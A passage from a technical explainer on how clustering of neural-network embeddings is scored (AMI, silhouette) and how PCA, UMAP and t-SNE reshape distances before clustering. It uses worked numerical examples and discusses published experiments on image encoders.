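*H* is entropy, the uncertainty about which label or cluster a random point has. MI is mutual information, how much knowing a point's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. E[MI] is the average MI for random clusters of the same sizes. The score is 1 when the clusters match the labels perfectly and about 0 when they are random.

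Suppose an algorithm sorts photographs of three cats and three dogs. It puts two cats in one cluster, and the third cat and all the dogs in the other.

- The labels are evenly split, so *H*(*U*) is 1 bit. The clusters have 2 and 4 members, so *H*(*V*) is 0.918. The mean is 0.959.
- Knowing that a photograph is in the first cluster settles its label. In the second, 0.811 bits of uncertainty remain. The average over all six photographs is 0.541, so MI is 1 − 0.541 = 0.459.
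- There are 15 ways to choose two photographs for the first cluster. Six of them pick two of the same animal and give the same MI, while the other nine give zero. E[MI] is therefore 0.184.

The AMI is (0.459 − 0.184) / (0.959 − 0.184), or about 0.36. Suppose the two cats in the first cluster were photographed indoors and the other four animals outdoors. The same clusters have an AMI of 1 when scored against labels for the setting.

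Real datasets show the same dependence on labels. Lowe and colleagues scored clusters of iNaturalist photographs at seven levels of biological classification, using a version of AMI that divides by the entropy of the labels alone. Scores were high for kingdom, phylum and class but at most 10 per cent for species. On the photographs of house numbers, the clusters seemed to follow the colour and font of the digits more than the digits themselves. AMI compares the clusters with the labels without using distances, so a low score can mean that the algorithm found a different grouping from the one in the labels.

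### Scoring clusters without labels

The silhouette score needs no labels. For each point,

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and *b* is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The overall score is the average over all points.

For example, the points 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line can be split into the clusters {0, 1} and {5, 6}. For the point 0, *a* is 1 and *b* is 5.5, so *s* is 4.5/5.5, or 0.82. For the point 1, *a* is 1 and *b* is 4.5, so *s* is 0.78. The other cluster is a mirror image, so the overall score is 0.80.

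If each point now gets an extra coordinate of its own, equal to √50 for that point and 0 for the others, every squared distance increases by 100. The distance between 0 and 1 becomes 10.05, and the distance between 0 and 6 becomes 11.66. The order of the distances stays the same, but the silhouette score drops from 0.80 to 0.10.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this construction to show that such additions do not affect t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. t-SNE has the same set of possible pictures for strongly and weakly separated clusters, and the silhouette score measured in the picture can be a perfect 1 in both cases. A silhouette score therefore means little unless the reader knows which space it was measured in. Lowe and colleagues measured it in both the original embedding space and a 50-dimensional UMAP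 space, and the scores covered a wider range in the UMAP space.

The score also favours round groups. If two concentric rings have radii 1 and 10, a point on the outer ring is on average 12.7 from the rest of its own ring but only 10.0 from the inner one. The point's score is −0.21, although the rings are separate.

### Why no criterion is neutral

Researchers might hope to avoid these choices by finding the one correct clustering rule. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no rule for turning distances into groups can meet three reasonable demands at once:

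- Scale invariance: changing the units, for example from metres to feet, does not change the clusters.
- Richness: every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: moving points closer together within clusters and farther apart between clusters does not change the clusters.

Richness, scale invariance and consistency cannot all hold. By richness, some distances *d*₁ put every point in its own cluster, and other distances *d*₂ put all the points in one cluster. If we multiply *d*₂ by a number so large that every distance exceeds the corresponding one in *d*₁, then by scale invariance all the points are still in one cluster. But the new distances are also *d*₁ with every gap between clusters widened, so by consistency every point must still be in its own cluster.

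Every algorithm therefore violates at least one of these conditions. With a fixed *k*, k-means always returns *k* clusters, which violates richness. Cutting a Ward tree at a fixed distance gives different clusters in different units, which violates scale invariance. HDBSCAN may split a cluster in two if each half becomes much tighter, which violates consistency.

Consistency is the most disputed demand, because when the two halves of a cluster each become tighter, it may well be better to split them. Kuroda and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if the result is a tree, which can contain both the large cluster and its halves. Many tree-building methods meet versions of all three demands, but Ward linkage does not, even when it can merge several tied clusters at once. The analyst must still choose where to cut the tree. But every method that meets the demands keeps any clusters that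 are separated widely enough, so the choice of criterion matters most for groups without clear gaps between them.

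## What PCA and UMAP change before clustering

Clustering algorithms use the distances between points, and PCA and UMAP change those distances before clustering. PCA drops some directions and keeps the rest unchanged. UMAP records which points are neighbours, discards the original coordinates and places a new set of points with roughly the same neighbours. The algorithm then clusters the new points, so its clusters are evidence about the original embeddings only as far as the reduction preserved their arrangement.

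### What PCA keeps and drops

PCA reduces embeddings to *d* dimensions by subtracting the average embedding from each one and recording its coordinates along the *d* directions of greatest variance. No other orthogonal projection onto *d* dimensions keeps more of the variance. Straight lines stay straight and distances never increase, but points that differ only in the discarded directions get the same coordinates.

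Dropping directions with PCA can make clusters easier to separate. In the earlier example of two round clusters in 768 dimensions, typical distances were almost the same within a cluster (39.2) as across clusters (39.5). The variance along the line joining the centres is 7.25, of which 1 comes from the scatter within each cluster and 6.25 from the centres, which each lie 2.5 from the overall mean. PCA therefore ranks this direction first. If it keeps that direction and nine others, typical distances become about 4.5 within a cluster and 6.7 across clusters. The contrast is slightly smaller in a real sample, because PCA also picks up directions in which the noise happens to be large.

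PCA does harm when the classes differ along a direction of small variance. Suppose 1,000 points form two long, thin, parallel clusters in a plane. Each has a standard deviation of 10 along its length and 0.2 across it, and their centres are 2 apart across the width. The overall variance is 100 along the length and 1.04 across it. One principal component keeps 99 per cent of the variance and merges the clusters completely. Spectral clustering could have separated them before PCA, because most points are about 0.1 from their nearest neighbour but about 2 from the other cluster. PCA does not hurt k-means here, since k-means would have failed anyway. Cutting both clusters halfway along their length lowers the sum of squared distances that k-means minimises by about 64 per point, while separating them lowers it by only 1.

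*Principal Component Analysis* (2018), a survey of the method, warns that the direction that best separates categories need not be the direction of greatest variance. According to *Maximum Margin Principal Components* (2017), this risk arises when the variance between classes is small relative to the variance of the whole dataset or the variance within classes. In *Clustering large number of extragalactic spectra of galaxies and quasars through canopies* (2013), four components accounted for 85 per cent of the variability in 702,248 spectra, but the points showed no clustering along the first component. By contrast, *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025) reports that classification accuracy for word embeddings of job descriptions rose sharply over the first ten components. Without labels, the variances alone cannot show whether the high-variance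 components separate the categories.

PCA can also remove curved structure. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) note in *UMAP* that PCA destroys much of the manifold structure in COIL-100, a set of 7,200 photographs that show each of 100 objects from 72 angles. Researchers often run PCA before a slower non-linear method to save time, but the later method cannot separate what PCA has already merged.

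### From distances to a weighted graph

McInnes and colleagues derive UMAP from topology and Riemannian geometry, but the program itself only builds a weighted graph and then draws it. The graph takes four steps:

1. For each point *i*, find the *k* nearest neighbours, using a fast approximate search. The default *k* is 15.
2. Subtract ρᵢ, the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour, from the distances to all *k* neighbours.
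3. Give the link from *i* to each neighbour *j* the weight *w*(*i*→*j*) = exp(−(*d*ᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ). Choose the scale σᵢ so that the *k* weights add up to log₂ *k*, which is about 3.9 when *k* is 15.
4. Combine the two directions into one weight, *v*ᵢⱼ = *w*(*i*→*j*) + *w*(*j*→*i*) − *w*(*i*→*j*) × *w*(*j*→*i*).

The last step is needed because *j* can be among *i*'s neighbours when *i* is not among *j*'s, and because the two points have different scales. If the two weights are treated as independent probabilities that a link exists, *v*ᵢⱼ is the probability that at least one of the links exists. For example, weights of 0.414 and 0.171 combine to 0.514.

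UMAP's rescaling assumes that the data lie on a manifold and are spread evenly over it. If so, a ball reaching a point's *k*-th neighbour would enclose the same volume wherever the point was. Real data rarely look this even, so UMAP gives each point its own unit of distance, chosen to make the spread look even. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024), a plain-language guide, describes this as reverse-engineering a space from which the data could have come by uniform sampling. McInnes and colleagues chose the total of log₂ *k* by experiment.

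For a point with three neighbours, UMAP's weights must add up to log₂ 3, or 1.585. If the neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3, subtracting the nearest distance leaves 0, 1 and 2, so the weights are 1, *x* and *x*², where *x* = exp(−1/σ). Solving *x* + *x*² = 0.585 gives *x* = 0.414 and σ = 1.13.

| Distances to the neighbours | After subtracting the nearest | σ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.13 | 1, 0.414, 0.171 |
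| 101, 102, 103 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.13 | 1, 0.414, 0.171 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 0, 10, 20 | 11.3 | 1, 0.414, 0.171 |
| 100.005, 100.020, 100.045 | 0, 0.015, 0.040 | 0.019 | 1, 0.459, 0.126 |

Adding a constant to every distance in a dataset doesn't change UMAP's graph, because the order of the neighbours and the gaps between them stay the same. Neighbours at distances of 101, 102 and 103 get the same weights as neighbours at 1, 2 and 3, even though the farthest is only 2 per cent farther away than the nearest in the first case and three times as far in the second. Multiplying every distance by a constant doesn't change the graph either.

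The last row of the table comes from adding 10,000 to the squares of 1, 2 and 3, which is roughly the effect of independent noise spread over thousands of coordinates. This changes the weights only a little. UMAP therefore largely corrects for distances becoming nearly equal in high dimension, but it cannot correct for random variation in the noise changing which points are nearest. In the two round clusters, subtracting ρᵢ removes none of the links to the wrong cluster.

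UMAP's weighting of neighbours also hides differences in density and isolation. A tight group with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 and a loose group with neighbours at 10, 20 and 30 get identical graphs. Topos Institute quotes UMAP's developers as warning that the method would put such regions "on an even footing". A point far from everything else still has a link of full weight to its nearest neighbour, so the layout pulls it towards the rest.

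### Placing the points

UMAP next gives every point a position **y** in a new space. Its similarity to another point at distance *r* in that space is

φ = 1/(1 + *a* *r*²ᵇ),

where the default settings are *a* ≈ 1.93 and *b* ≈ 0.79. The similarity is 1 for points in the same place, 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.34 at a distance of 1. The published aim is to make these similarities match the graph weights by minimising

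−Σ [*v*ᵢⱼ log φᵢⱼ + (1 − *v*ᵢⱼ) log(1 − φᵢⱼ)]

over all pairs of points. The left-hand term pulls linked points together, and the right-hand term pushes unlinked points apart.

UMAP usually takes the points' starting positions from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, as in spectral clustering. It then makes many passes over the graph, selecting each link with a probability equal to its weight and moving the two ends of each selected link closer together. After each pull, it pushes one end away from a few randomly chosen points, five by default. The moves shrink over the run until the layout settles.

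Random pushes save a great deal of time, because 50,000 points form about 1.25 billion pairs. They also change what the program minimises.

### Why the weights hardly matter

In the published formula, almost every unlinked pair repels with a weight close to 1. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated the average effect of the random pushes and found a weight of only

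(*d*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ) × *m* / 2*n*,

where *d*ᵢ is the sum of the weights on point *i*'s links, *m* is the number of pushes per pull and *n* is the number of points. With 50,000 points, 15 neighbours and five pushes, this is about 7.8 × 5 / 100,000, or 0.00039. In a dataset of cells from the roundworm *C. elegans*, the average intended weight was 0.9999 and the largest actual weight was 0.0043.

For any one pair, the similarity that minimises the actual loss is *v*ᵢⱼ divided by the sum of *v*ᵢⱼ and the repulsive weight. This is 0 for an unlinked pair, 0.999 for a link of weight 0.414 and 0.998 for a link of weight 0.171. If nothing else acted on the two linked pairs, the published formula would place them at distances of about 0.82 and 1.79, and the actual loss would place them at about 0.008 and 0.014. The target similarity therefore depends almost entirely on whether two points are linked, and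 very little on the link's weight. The weights still affect how often each link gets a pull. Damrich and Hamprecht tested how much this matters by inverting the weights on the roundworm data, so that each cell's strongest link was to the farthest of its neighbours. The picture was similar, and they thought it slightly better.

On a small test set, UMAP's published loss was lower for a layout with all points infinitely far apart than for the layout UMAP produced, so minimising that loss exactly would scatter the data. UMAP instead pushes randomly sampled points apart, which makes total attraction and total repulsion similar in size. Damrich and Hamprecht tentatively suggest that this balance explains why UMAP works so well.

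UMAP's weak repulsion distorts shapes. Damrich and Hamprecht scattered 1,000 points evenly over a flat ring and ran UMAP with a two-dimensional output, starting from the original positions. The points were already two-dimensional, so a faithful method would have left them in place. UMAP kept the circular outline but shrank the ring's width almost to zero. It also turned some cell types in the roundworm data into thin curves, although they varied in two directions under PCA. A one-dimensional strand in a UMAP layout is therefore poor evidence that the embeddings lie on a curve, and a dimension estimated from the output could be too low.

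The same mechanism makes UMAP's clusters tighter than those of t-SNE. *From t-SNE to UMAP with Contrastive Learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) traces the difference to the similarity summed over all pairs of points. In t-SNE this total is typically 50 to 100 times the number of points. UMAP's sampling in effect sets a target equal to the number of pairs divided by *m*. For MNIST's 70,000 handwritten digits, that target is about 490 million, compared with a total of 3.5 to 7 million for t-SNE, and linked points must crowd together to approach it. The gap widens as the dataset grows. When Damrich and colleagues made the target adjustable, raising it made the clusters smaller and farther apart until they began to merge, and lowering it far enough made them overlap. How compact the clusters look therefore depends partly on the method.

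### How close UMAP is to spectral clustering

If UMAP reduces the data to a list of links, it should resemble spectral clustering, which also works from a neighbour graph. Yang (2026), in *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*, proves a version of this. With weighted links and several coordinates per point, the mismatch that spectral clustering minimises is

Σ *v*ᵢⱼ |**y**ᵢ − **y**ⱼ|².

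If UMAP used the Gaussian similarity exp(−*r*²/2τ), where the constant τ sets the width, the logarithm in the attractive term would cancel the exponential. Each link would then contribute *v*ᵢⱼ *r*²/2τ, so the attractive term would equal the same sum up to a constant factor.

With UMAP's own similarity, the attractive term for each link is log(1 + *a* *r*²ᵇ). Yang sets *b* to 1 and notes that log(1 + *a* *r*²) is close to *a* *r*² when linked points are very close together, which approximately recovers the sum of squares. The default *b* is about 0.79, which makes the approximation looser. At a distance of 0.1, the default term is 0.049 and Yang's approximation is 0.019. Both grow with distance, so minimizing either one favors layouts that keep linked points together, but they weight long and short links differently.

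The two methods differ in how they stop all the points from collapsing to one place, which would make the attractive term zero. Spectral clustering requires the new coordinates to be perpendicular to one another and of fixed length, while UMAP pushes random pairs of points apart. Yang argues that these two approaches play the same structural role but acknowledges that UMAP's repulsive term also differs in form from the one in the earlier theorem on which the proof relies. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its theorem. Only UMAP's starting layout exactly solves a spectral problem, and the rest of the run moves away from that solution.

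Running k-means on a UMAP layout is close to running spectral clustering on the same neighbour graph, so agreement between the two does not independently confirm that the clusters are real. A similar caution applies to t-SNE, because *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) shows that t-SNE's opening phase, which temporarily multiplies the attraction between neighbouring points, can behave like a spectral method. In one test on 10,000 handwritten digits, the clusters formed almost entirely in that phase, and the later phase only rearranged them.

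### The output dimension is a setting

These steps don't estimate the data's dimension. McInnes and colleagues list UMAP's "target embedding dimension" as a number the user supplies, like the number of neighbours, the minimum spacing between points and the number of passes. A user who asks for two coordinates gets two, whether the data lie on a circle or fill a 768-dimensional ball. Lowe and colleagues used UMAP to reduce image embeddings to 50 dimensions, a number they chose themselves.

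The user chooses the number of output dimensions in both PCA and UMAP. PCA gives the variance along every direction, so the user can see how much variance each cut-off would discard, but UMAP has no equivalent measure. McInnes and colleagues state that UMAP's output dimensions "have no specific meaning" and recommend PCA where interpretation matters.

UMAP's result also depends on the number of neighbours, which McInnes and colleagues describe as the scale at which UMAP treats the manifold as roughly flat. Small values keep fine detail but tend to break the graph into many separate pieces, while large values join the pieces and average out the detail. The number of clusters found at a single setting can therefore depend as much on that setting as on the data.

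### Clusters from noise and from chance

Because UMAP assumes that the data have manifold structure, it can produce such structure where there is none. McInnes and colleagues compare this to people seeing constellations among the stars. They illustrate it with points scattered uniformly at random through a solid cube, which form no clusters and lie on no lower-dimensional surface. With a small number of neighbours, the layout showed structure that came only from random sampling. In any random scatter, some points happen to lie close together. A small neighbourhood links those points mostly to one another, and the weak repulsion then lets each clump contract.

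The effect fades as the number of points grows. McInnes and colleagues advise care with small, noisy samples, especially datasets of fewer than 500 points, where the program's approximations can give poor layouts. They left the detection of spurious layouts to future research.

Random choices within a UMAP run can also change the picture. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) ran UMAP several times on a dataset of fibre tracts with identical default settings and obtained different pictures, some with visual artefacts that others lacked. The silhouette score was lower for the worse picture, but it uses only the positions in the picture, so it couldn't show whether a flaw came from the data or from the layout. That requires a comparison with the neighbour relationships in the original space.

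### Strong and weak clusters with the same picture

Mathematicians have proved more about t-SNE than about UMAP. Its weight for the link from *i* to *j* is

exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₗ exp(−*d*ᵢₗ²/2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all other points *l*. Adding a constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies the top and every term in the bottom by exp(−*C*/2σᵢ²), which cancels. The weights do not change at all, and neither does any layout based on them.

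Bergam and colleagues proved that strongly and weakly separated clusters can have the same t-SNE pictures. Their construction makes a copy of a dataset with its silhouette score reduced to any chosen fraction of the original. They applied it to measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and the weakly clustered copy gave an essentially indistinguishable picture. The copy keeps the order of all the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. The theorem is therefore about how far apart clusters are, and in this example t-SNE did not create the groups.

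t-SNE can also show structure that is almost absent from the data. If every point in a set is the same distance from every other, the set has no clusters. Bergam and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small changes to such a set can make t-SNE produce any picture it can converge to for that number of points. With 200 points, they obtained very different pictures by changing the squared distances by no more than 1 per cent.

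UMAP behaves much like t-SNE, although the same theorem doesn't hold for it. As the last row of the table of weights shows, its graph stays the same when a constant is added to the distances, but not when one is added to their squares. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the blood cells and on the weakly clustered copy, the clusters looked much the same but were in different positions. On the sets of 200 nearly equidistant points, UMAP was as unstable as t-SNE.

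In earlier work, by contrast, Linderman and Steinerberger prove that t-SNE separates data that are well clustered to begin with. They assume that the weight between any two points in the same cluster is above a certain minimum. With suitable settings, each cluster in the plot then shrinks at an exponential rate to a small ball, whose size depends on the weights between its points and those in other clusters. If the starting positions are random, two clusters are very unlikely to end up in the same place. Data that meet the condition have at least as many clusters as the plot has separate groups.

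These results are compatible with those of Bergam and colleagues, because Linderman and Steinerberger define a cluster by t-SNE's weights. Adding a constant to the squared distances doesn't change the weights, so a dataset that meets the condition still meets it after the constant has reduced its silhouette score almost to zero. In the two round clusters in 768 dimensions, a difference in distance of less than 1 per cent reflects a real division, but in another dataset a difference of that size might be an accident of measurement. The picture would look the same in both cases, and only a check on the original embeddings, or on new data, could distinguish them.

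t-SNE can also lose clusters that are in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, then added one point at the overall mean. The original points were all at least about 63 apart, but each was about 45 from the mean, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of them, and the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE picture. One such point affected UMAP less, but several changed the shapes of its clusters considerably.

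Clusters are easier for these methods than continuous shapes. Linderman and Steinerberger report that t-SNE with default settings tangled a straight line in three dimensions, because the random starting positions left crossings that it could not undo. Stronger attraction in the opening phase untangled the line, but it also contracted a rolled-up sheet into a correctly ordered line, losing one of the sheet's two dimensions.

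### How many neighbours a layout can keep

UMAP's graph is mostly a list of neighbours, so a natural test of the layout is whether neighbours in the graph remain neighbours. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, asked how many dimensions a layout needs for this. A layout preserves a graph at level α if, for some distance *r*, all linked points are less than *r* apart and all unlinked points are at least α*r* apart. When α is 1, linking every pair closer than *r* recovers the graph.

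For all but a vanishing share of graphs on *n* points, they prove that the dimension must be at least

(log₂ *n* − 2) / (2 log₂(8/α)).

With 50,000 points and α equal to 1, the bound is (15.6 − 2)/6, or about 2.3. It applies to the doubling dimension, which is the smallest whole number *D* such that 2ᴰ balls of half the radius can always cover a ball. The plane has a doubling dimension of 3, because four half-size discs cannot cover a disc and eight can. The bound therefore permits both 50 dimensions and a flat plot of 50,000 points. It excludes a flat plot only above 2²⁰ points, or about a million.

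That bound holds for every kind of space, including very irregular ones. Snoeck and colleagues prove a far stricter bound for Euclidean space, where UMAP puts its points: when α is 1, most graphs need at least *n*/15 − 1/4 dimensions, or about 3,333 for 50,000 points. Fifty-dimensional Euclidean space has a doubling dimension of at most 117, so most graphs on 50,000 points do not fit in a plane or in 50 dimensions.

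"Most graphs" are very different from the ones UMAP builds. A graph picked at random from all possible graphs on 50,000 points links about half of all pairs, which gives each point some 25,000 neighbours instead of 15 or so. Snoeck and colleagues treat sparse graphs separately. For typical graphs with 16 links per point, their bound at 50,000 points is only about 1.9, and the strict Euclidean bound does not apply. Neighbour graphs of embeddings are also not random, because two neighbours of the same point are often neighbours of each other. The theorems show that no layout method can guarantee that it will keep every neighbourhood, but they do not show that a particular 50-dimensional reduction of image embeddings has lost any.

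A simpler argument shows that flat plots must lose some neighbour relationships. Six 60-degree sectors cover the plane around a point P, and any two points in the same sector are closer to each other than the farther one is to P. If eleven points in one sector all had P among their ten nearest neighbours, the one farthest from P would have ten points closer to it than P, a contradiction. So at most ten points per sector, or 60 in total, can have P among their ten nearest. Each hub that Nielsen and colleagues found among language-model activations was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 points, so any flat layout must break at least 40 of these relationships per hub. The limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is no obstacle to a 50-dimensional layout.

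Snoeck and colleagues point out that their bounds concern individual neighbours, and that a layout can misplace many of these while keeping the overall groups intact. Researchers who want only the groups can skip the layout. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (2026) applies standard graph algorithms directly to the neighbour graph that UMAP builds and normally discards, which avoids the layout's distortions.

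## Experiments where reduction improved clustering

When the data have labels, researchers can easily test whether reduction helps by clustering the embeddings with and without it and comparing both results with the labels. Lowe and colleagues did this for 14 trained image networks, and the comparison led them to their remark about a low-dimensional, non-linear manifold.

### A search scored by labels

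All 14 networks learned only from ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Two of them learned to predict the category. Six learned without labels, each by one of four methods. MoCo-v3, DINO and VICReg train a network to give matching embeddings to differently altered copies of the same picture, while MAE hides large parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. Lowe and colleagues made the last six by fine-tuning the label-free ones, which means training them further on the ImageNet categories.

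They wanted to cluster kinds of images that the networks had never seen, so they left out DINOv2, a stronger encoder whose training images overlap with all the usual test sets. Their 26 test datasets included ImageNet photographs, sketches, aircraft, insects, faces, satellite pictures and slides of tumour tissue. Besides the four clustering algorithms described earlier, they used affinity propagation, which chooses representative points by passing messages between pairs of points.

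Each algorithm has settings, and Lowe and colleagues chose them before touching the test datasets. They used images from the ImageNet training set and from two ten-class subsets of it, Imagenette, whose classes are easy to tell apart, and Imagewoof, whose classes are similar. They started with the reduction step and considered these options:

- no reduction
- PCA, UMAP or PaCMAP (another method that lays out points by their neighbours) to 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 dimensions
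- PCA with as many directions as it takes to hold a chosen share of the variance, from 75 to 95 per cent.

UMAP used 30 neighbours and a minimum spacing of zero. For each encoder and algorithm, Lowe and colleagues chose the reduction with the highest average AMI, a chance-corrected measure of agreement with the labels. The full ImageNet set counted double in this average. They then fixed the reduction and tuned the remaining settings one at a time. During the search, they gave k-means and agglomerative clustering the true number of classes.

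Lowe and colleagues therefore used the labels to choose the best reduction for each algorithm, and they compared reductions only on images from the networks' own training set. On the 26 test datasets, they ran each algorithm only with the reduction chosen for it. Their evidence that clustering works better with UMAP than without reduction thus comes from one large collection and two subsets of it.

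### Where UMAP won and where it lost

UMAP worked best for most trained networks, and the number of output dimensions hardly mattered between 5 and 200. Lowe and colleagues chose 50 for all of them. PaCMAP was consistently worse than UMAP, even with the same number of neighbours. The table gives the best option for each kind of input.

| Input | k-means | Agglomerative | Affinity propagation | HDBSCAN | Spectral |
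|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | PCA | PCA | PCA | UMAP | none |
| Two untrained networks | PCA | PCA | PCA | UMAP | PCA |
| 13 trained networks (all but MAE) | UMAP | UMAP | UMAP | UMAP | none or PCA |
| MAE, summary token | PCA | PCA | PCA | PCA | none |
| MAE, average over the image | PCA | PCA | UMAP | UMAP | none |

Raw pixels and networks with random weights generally needed at least 100 PCA dimensions, because their variance is spread over many directions. The exception was HDBSCAN, which did best with UMAP even in these cases, so UMAP can give the best results without a trained network.

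MAE was an exception among the trained networks. Lowe and colleagues took its embedding both from a summary token, which MAE's training objective doesn't use, and from the average of the image's patch tokens. UMAP did poorly on the summary token and about as well as PCA on the average. After they fine-tuned MAE on the ImageNet categories, UMAP was the best choice for every clustering algorithm except spectral clustering. Fine-tuning didn't change the architecture, so the difference came from the training task.

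Spectral clustering did worse with UMAP than without it, which Lowe and colleagues attribute to UMAP's failure to preserve distances. For the 13 other trained networks, spectral clustering did best on unreduced embeddings in five cases and after PCA in eight.

### Scores on the test datasets

With these settings, how well the clusters matched the labels varied widely between datasets. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, k-means on the embeddings of the label-trained ResNet-50 scored 73 for ImageNet's own test photographs, 81 for handwritten digits, 15 for types of aircraft and 5 for house numbers. Agglomerative clustering with the true number of clusters performed slightly better overall than the other algorithms.

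Algorithms that choose the number of clusters themselves produced widely different counts, even though they all worked on 50-dimensional UMAP reductions. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and with the same ResNet-50, affinity propagation found 227 clusters, agglomerative clustering with a distance cut-off found 257, and HDBSCAN found 1,181. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they found 54, 54 and 228. Lowe and colleagues note that the "right" number is ambiguous, because categories nest inside one another and a class can often be divided further.

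They also tested whether the silhouette score could replace AMI when there are no labels. For each algorithm, they ranked every combination of dataset and encoder by each score and compared the two rankings. The rankings agreed strongly, and more so when they measured the silhouette score in the UMAP space than in the original one. This contradicts a 2022 study by Xu, Lowe and Trappenberg, which found the silhouette score inconsistent.

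There were exceptions. For house numbers, the silhouette scores were about as high as for other datasets, although the clusters had almost nothing to do with the digits. HDBSCAN's silhouette scores were often well below zero, because its clusters can have irregular shapes. For untrained networks, the two scores were not well related. The rankings also pool easy and hard datasets, so much of the agreement could come from datasets that do well on both scores whichever encoder produces the embeddings. This makes the agreement weaker evidence that the silhouette can be used to pick the better of two clusterings of the same images. Lowe and colleagues call the use of the silhouette as a substitute for labels "currently unvalidated" and advise checking it on a small labelled sample.

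### From "consistent with" to "lie on"

Lowe and colleagues state their conclusion about geometry with varying strength. In the main text, they call the results of their search "consistent with the idea" that networks place their inputs on a low-dimensional, non-linear manifold, and in the conclusion they call them "indicative of" such a manifold. In the appendix, they write without hedging that the outputs of encoders trained on a whole-image task "lie on a low-dimensional manifold", which UMAP and spectral clustering can discover and PCA cannot. They describe raw pixels and the outputs of untrained networks as "distributed amorphously".

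In each case, the evidence is which reduction gave the best AMI. The results also include a counterexample to the description of raw pixels as "amorphous". On the unreduced pixels of handwritten digits, spectral clustering scored 70, as high as on the embeddings of the label-trained ResNet-50. On the same pixels, HDBSCAN after UMAP scored 65 and k-means after PCA only 44. The pixels of digits evidently have a structure that a neighbour graph can capture without any trained network, so "amorphous" fits the ImageNet photographs better than images in general.

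### How large the gain is

Lowe and colleagues report which reduction performed best, but not by how much. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) gives margins for DINOv2, an encoder they left out. The study asked whether large collections of web images differ in content. Earlier work had trained classifiers to guess which collection an image came from, and had taken their accuracy of about 85 per cent as a sign that the contents differ. Saleknia and Sabokrou suspected that the classifiers relied on traces of each image's original resolution.

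To leave such traces out, they clustered DINOv2 embeddings without labels. They reduced the embeddings to 20 dimensions with UMAP and ran k-means from 100 random starts, with as many clusters as collections. They then matched each cluster to one collection, choosing the matching that labelled the most images correctly. The clustering accuracy is the share of images labelled correctly. For three collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp), chance is 33.3 per cent. They also ran the method on CIFAR-10 to check that it can find real categories.

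In an appendix, they repeated both tests with PCA and with no reduction. The table gives percentages for accuracy and normalised mutual information (NMI), which is similar to AMI but not corrected for chance.

| Reduction | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NMI | Three collections, accuracy | Three collections, NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 74.1 | 40.0 | 4.2 |
| PCA, 20 dimensions | 75.6 | 73.9 | 40.0 | 4.2 |
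| UMAP, 20 dimensions | 81.8 | 88.7 | 47.0 | 6.6 |

PCA made almost no difference on either task. UMAP raised accuracy by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6.9 points on the three collections, a task that Saleknia and Sabokrou chose as an example of data with hardly any separate groups. On the three collections, accuracy above chance doubled, from 6.7 points to 13.6. NMI rose much more on CIFAR-10 than on the three collections.

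Saleknia and Sabokrou take the rise on both tasks as a sign that UMAP preserves the relationships in the data "without inventing false structure". But they interpret two gains of the same size differently. They call the unreduced score "only marginally lower" than the UMAP score when arguing that the collections barely differ, yet they take the gain on CIFAR-10 to suggest that UMAP preserves meaning better than PCA.

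The gain on the collections seems to reflect a difference in the pictures themselves. Among the images that k-means had assigned to the right collection, Saleknia and Sabokrou saw a theme for each collection: people and indoor scenes in CC, product photographs in DataComp, and landscapes and streets in YFCC. They then sorted these images by theme using CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP placed between 84 and 86 per cent of the images from each collection under the expected theme. This is a favourable test, because the researchers wrote the captions after seeing the clusters and left out the images that k-means had put in the wrong one. The result supports a real difference in content between the collections, but it does not show whether UMAP made that difference look sharper than it is.

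In another test, Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged the DataComp images with a program that adds fine detail, then used UMAP and k-means to try to separate the enlarged copies from the originals. Clustering scored 50.01 per cent, no better than chance. A linear classifier trained with labels on the same DINOv2 embeddings scored 76.6 per cent, so the embeddings did contain the difference, even though clustering missed it. They see the clustering result as a strength of their method, since the difference is irrelevant to what the pictures show.

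Their other checks were consistent with the earlier search. When they varied the UMAP output from 20 to 50 dimensions, the smallest DINOv2 model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 81.7 and 81.9 per cent. Spectral clustering after UMAP scored 71.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, lower than k-means at 81.8 and agglomerative clustering at 84.5.

### How UMAP helps a density-based method

Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning*, examined why UMAP makes clusters easier to find. They paired it with DBSCAN, a simpler predecessor of HDBSCAN that uses one fixed radius. DBSCAN treats a point as part of a dense region if enough other points lie within the radius, and joins dense points within the radius of each other.

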